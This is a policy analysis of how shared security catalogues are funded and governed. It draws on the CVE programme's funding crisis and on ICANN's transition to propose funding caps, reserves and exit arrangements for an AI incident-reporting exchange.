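CISA at first told a reporter that the contract would lapse and that it was working urgently to limit the damage. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that the agency extended the contract late that night, but CISA did not announce this until Wednesday. A group of CVE Board members had by then launched a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. According to the security company blog ThreatDown, the launch came a few hours before CISA's announcement.

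According to The Record (2025), the $57.8 million contract already gave CISA the option to extend it until 16 March 2026. It is unclear why CISA waited until the last night to use that option. Tweakers noted that the Trump administration was then cutting spending under Elon Musk, and that agencies were ending many contracts abruptly and often without explanation.

Nothing suggests that anyone in government wanted to change a CVE record. But any funder, public or private, that can stop a catalogue by not signing a form has a strong bargaining position on every other question about it, such as who runs it and which improvements come first.

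### The alternatives that followed

The CVE Foundation's founders had been preparing for about a year. They said their aim was "eliminating a single point of failure", according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). The Stack reported that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering vulnerabilities. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed its own identification system. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the main system faltered.

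These efforts show that people will build replacements quickly when they fear losing a shared catalogue. The replacements can also make flaws harder to track, because the same flaw may have a CVE number, a European number and a decentralised number. The European database reduced this problem by building on CVE identifiers, but that meant it would have been disrupted if the CVE programme had stopped.

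In September 2025, CISA (2025) argued against handing the programme to a private body. It wrote that software companies have to choose between telling users about flaws and protecting their own business, and that other models of stewardship could be open to "undue financial pressures or contribution-driven influence". Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, warned of "industry capture", according to The Record. CISA was defending its own role, but it made a good argument against a foundation that depends on donations from software vendors. The argument does not cover the April scare, in which the financial pressure came from the government.

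CISA also promised that CVE data would stay free and open, and said it was evaluating ways to diversify the funding. The CVE Foundation replied that the document supported the foundation's vision.

### The CVE programme at the end of 2026

CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to run the CVE programme, and in January 2026 the CVE Board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, said the programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now had protected funding. The foundation began to reconsider its plans, and Allor suggested that it made more sense to work with the existing programme than to fight it.

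Outsiders cannot judge how secure the arrangement is because the contract is secret. One board member asked for it at several meetings, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A freedom-of-information request had gone unanswered by March. A board of 24 people advises on the programme, but MITRE makes the final decisions. The CVE Board minutes for September 2026 list three CISA employees as members. CISA would have considerable influence even without those seats because it pays MITRE.

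A law could make the arrangement harder to end by accident. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill. In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make the programme less adaptable (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Such a law would not by itself give the programme a second source of funding.

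In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) reported that CISA promised in September to sustain the programme "into the foreseeable future". Some experts still questioned whether an agency with a shrinking budget should be in charge. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of the things it proposed to track but did not share the figures. The protected funding also depends on Congress, which passed a stopgap budget in September that ran only into early December.

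On 3 December ENISA announced that it had joined CISA and MITRE as the third Top-Level Root, the highest rank among the bodies that supervise CVE numbering. ENISA will recruit and supervise European numbering authorities, help settle disputes and contribute to the programme's policies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*. Existing European authorities can choose whether to move under ENISA.

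This is a real change in governance because a body outside the US government now has a place at the top, but nobody has yet announced that Europe will pay part of MITRE's costs. If US funding stopped, ENISA could probably keep part of the system going, though in April one of its managers described its team as very small.

### The AI Incident Database's sponsors

The AI Incident Database began with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. Its non-profit host now asks the public for donations. The database also has corporate sponsors, led by Trustible, whose customers receive alerts when a new incident involves a vendor or model they use.

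A developer would benefit if the database left out that developer's failures, but Trustible benefits from a steady supply of incidents, because each alert gives customers a reason to keep subscribing. If the sponsorship ever affected the editors, it would more likely make them accept weak reports than hide strong ones.

Trustible has promised to stay out of editorial decisions, and says that the editors will follow their published methodology and that the results of joint research will be public. Its chief technology officer said the database is credible because it has kept editorial control in-house. Trustible also has a practical reason to keep these promises, since its own risk categories draw heavily on the database and would lose value if people stopped trusting it.

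The announcement of Trustible's sponsorship gives neither the amount nor the duration, so outsiders cannot tell whether losing Trustible would cost the database 5 percent of its income or half. Publishing each sponsor's share of income and the date its support ends would fix this and take almost no work.

Anyone can download a complete copy of the database from its website, so a sponsor that left could not take the collection with it.

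### Dues, levies, grants and endowments

| Source of money | Who could threaten to withdraw it | When the threat is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Membership dues | The largest members | Before the annual renewal |
| Voluntary levy on developers | Any large developer, or several together | After a finding that embarrasses them |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature that created it | When companies lobby against it |
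| Public grant | The government or the agency that manages it | When a budget or contract expires |
| Endowment | Nobody, once the donors have paid | While the host is still raising the money |

Dues are the easiest funding to start with, since a consortium such as SAFE can collect them from its members. But the companies paying them are also the ones whose incidents are reported, and this conflict of interest would be worse if larger payments bought more board seats.

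A levy follows a formula, so the host does not have to ask each company for money every year. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan for a common assessment fund, large developers might pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million a year for each company. That is close to the average audit fee of a large American listed company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A similar levy could fund an incident exchange. Contributions would need a cap, because the biggest spender would also be the biggest contributor, and a company could still leave unless a law required it to pay.

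Public grants let the host operate without company money but expose it to political decisions, as the CVE case shows. Other public arrangements also depend on renewal. In July 2026, industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the information-sharing law that Congress keeps renewing for short periods, according to Federal News Network.

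An endowment gives the host the most independence but is the hardest funding to raise. A host that spent $12 million a year and drew 4 percent a year from its investments would need $300 million, which equals six years of one company's payments at the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range. Once the endowment was raised, neither donors nor anyone else could punish the host by withholding money, so it would keep its income even if it became slow or careless. The host would therefore need a board that members and the public could replace.

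### A budget with a cap

Suppose an exchange costs $12 million a year, near the lower end of what Croxton and colleagues estimated for a federal reporting hub. Under its charter, no payer may provide more than 15 percent, or $1.8 million, and companies with the same owner count as one payer.

| Payer | Amount per year | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| US government | $1.8 million | 15% |
| European governments, through one agency | $1.8 million | 15% |
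| Two charitable foundations | $1.2 million each | 20% in total |
| Five large AI developers | $720,000 each | 30% in total |
| 200 smaller members | $9,000 each | 15% in total |
| Income from a small endowment | $600,000 | 5% |

If the US government withdrew, the exchange would be $150,000 a month short. CISA and MITRE took about nine months to settle the CVE programme's funding even though both wanted an agreement, so finding a new payer might take 18 months. Covering the gap for that long would require $2.7 million, less than three months of the exchange's total spending. An exchange with a single payer would need $18 million to cover the same period.

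The required reserve, in months of spending, is the share of the budget lost multiplied by the number of months needed to replace it. A six-month reserve, or $6 million, would last as follows.

| What the exchange loses | Shortfall per month | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two largest payers | $150,000 | 40 months |
| All five large developers | $300,000 | 20 months |
| A single payer that funded everything | $1 million | 6 months |

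The most worrying loss would be all five developers at once, because they might all dislike the same finding. Capping each payer's share of the funding would not protect against this, so the charter should also cap each industry segment's share, perhaps at 30 percent.

The exchange would need the reserve from the start, because a large sponsor could do it the most harm in its early years. If it saved 5 percent of its budget every year, it would take ten years to build up $6 million. The founders could instead fund the reserve with a one-time gift.

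The cap needs an exception for when a funder leaves. Without the US money, the budget would fall to $10.2 million and the European share would rise from 15 to nearly 18 percent. Making the Europeans cut their grant then would widen the shortfall, so the charter could allow a year or two to find new funders.

### Leaving the host

If money problems or capture ruined a host, its users would want to move to another one. Their ability to leave also gives the director of a healthy host a reason to treat them fairly. Four arrangements make leaving practical.

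An open licence gives anyone permanent permission to copy and republish the findings. Without one, a successor host could face a copyright claim from the old host or whoever bought its assets.

Mirrored copies are also necessary, because permission to copy is no use once the website has gone. Several universities or agencies in different countries could each keep a copy that updates every day. Mirrors would preserve existing records but not add new ones. During the CVE scare, old records would have stayed available on GitHub, but new entries would have stopped, according to CPO Magazine (2025).

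An incident's identifier should contain a year and a number, but not the host's name or web address, so that references in reports and software still work after the database moves to a new host. The exchange could assign blocks of numbers in advance to two or three other organisations, which could then continue numbering immediately if the host fails, without giving the same number to different incidents.

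A trusteeship plan names a successor host and says when it takes over. The plan might start automatically if reserves fell below three months of spending or if the host missed its publication deadlines for half a year. An outside trustee would then pay the analysts to finish open cases, and would transfer the domain name, the software and the mirrors' contact lists to the successor. The trustee should not be a member, since members could otherwise profit from a collapse.

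Transferring a database to a new host works best for public data. One like the AI Incident Database could move within days, but confidential reports cannot simply be copied elsewhere. A developer that gave its logs to one host did not agree to let another read them. The new host might be in a country whose courts could order it to hand them over, or it might employ people from the developer's competitors. If the original host went bankrupt, a court might treat the reports as property to sell unless the host's contracts prevented this.

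An exchange could reduce the problem by asking for consent when a company files a report. The company would approve a named successor, or choose to have its report returned or destroyed if the host closed. The host could keep an encrypted backup and divide the key among five trustees so that any three could open the backup. This would protect the reports against one dishonest trustee or two missing ones.

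Letting companies have their reports destroyed would give them another way to bias the findings. If one developer had filed 30 of an exchange's 100 reports and had them all destroyed, the successor host could no longer check conclusions drawn from them. The host should therefore write a de-identified account of each case soon after the case closes, and the company should agree at the start that this account will be kept even if its reports are destroyed. NASA has an easier task because it already destroys pilots' original reports and keeps only versions without names.

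Even with these rules, a threat to leave would put less pressure on the host of a confidential exchange than on the host of a public catalogue. SAFE's members could take copies of the lessons, but not of one another's reports. The host would know this, so the limits on its funders matter more.

### How the internet's naming system changed hands

In his CircleID article, Gabriel Accascina bases his warning about SAFE on the example of ICANN, the internet naming body, whose transition out of US oversight lasted from 1998 to 2016. He does not object to private leadership, which he thinks made ICANN quick and technically competent and protected it from government machinery.

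In those years ICANN ran the naming functions under a contract with the US Commerce Department, much as MITRE runs the CVE catalogue under a contract with CISA. Other governments objected that one country had special power over a system everyone used. In March 2014 the department offered to give up that power if internet users, companies and engineers agreed on a replacement that did not put governments in charge. These groups took about two years to write the plan, and the contract ended on 1 October 2016.

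The plan gave the communities that rely on ICANN the power to remove its directors and, after a long review, to move the naming functions to a different operator. ICANN lost no income when the government withdrew, because it was funded by domain name fees and the contract had paid it nothing. The CVE programme has no such fees, so a similar transfer would require someone to find funding first.

The delay in ICANN's case was survivable because the naming system kept working and the records were public. An AI exchange that waited as long would by then hold years of confidential reports that would be hard to move. Before they file their first report, companies will have the most power to insist on a named successor and a right to replace the host.
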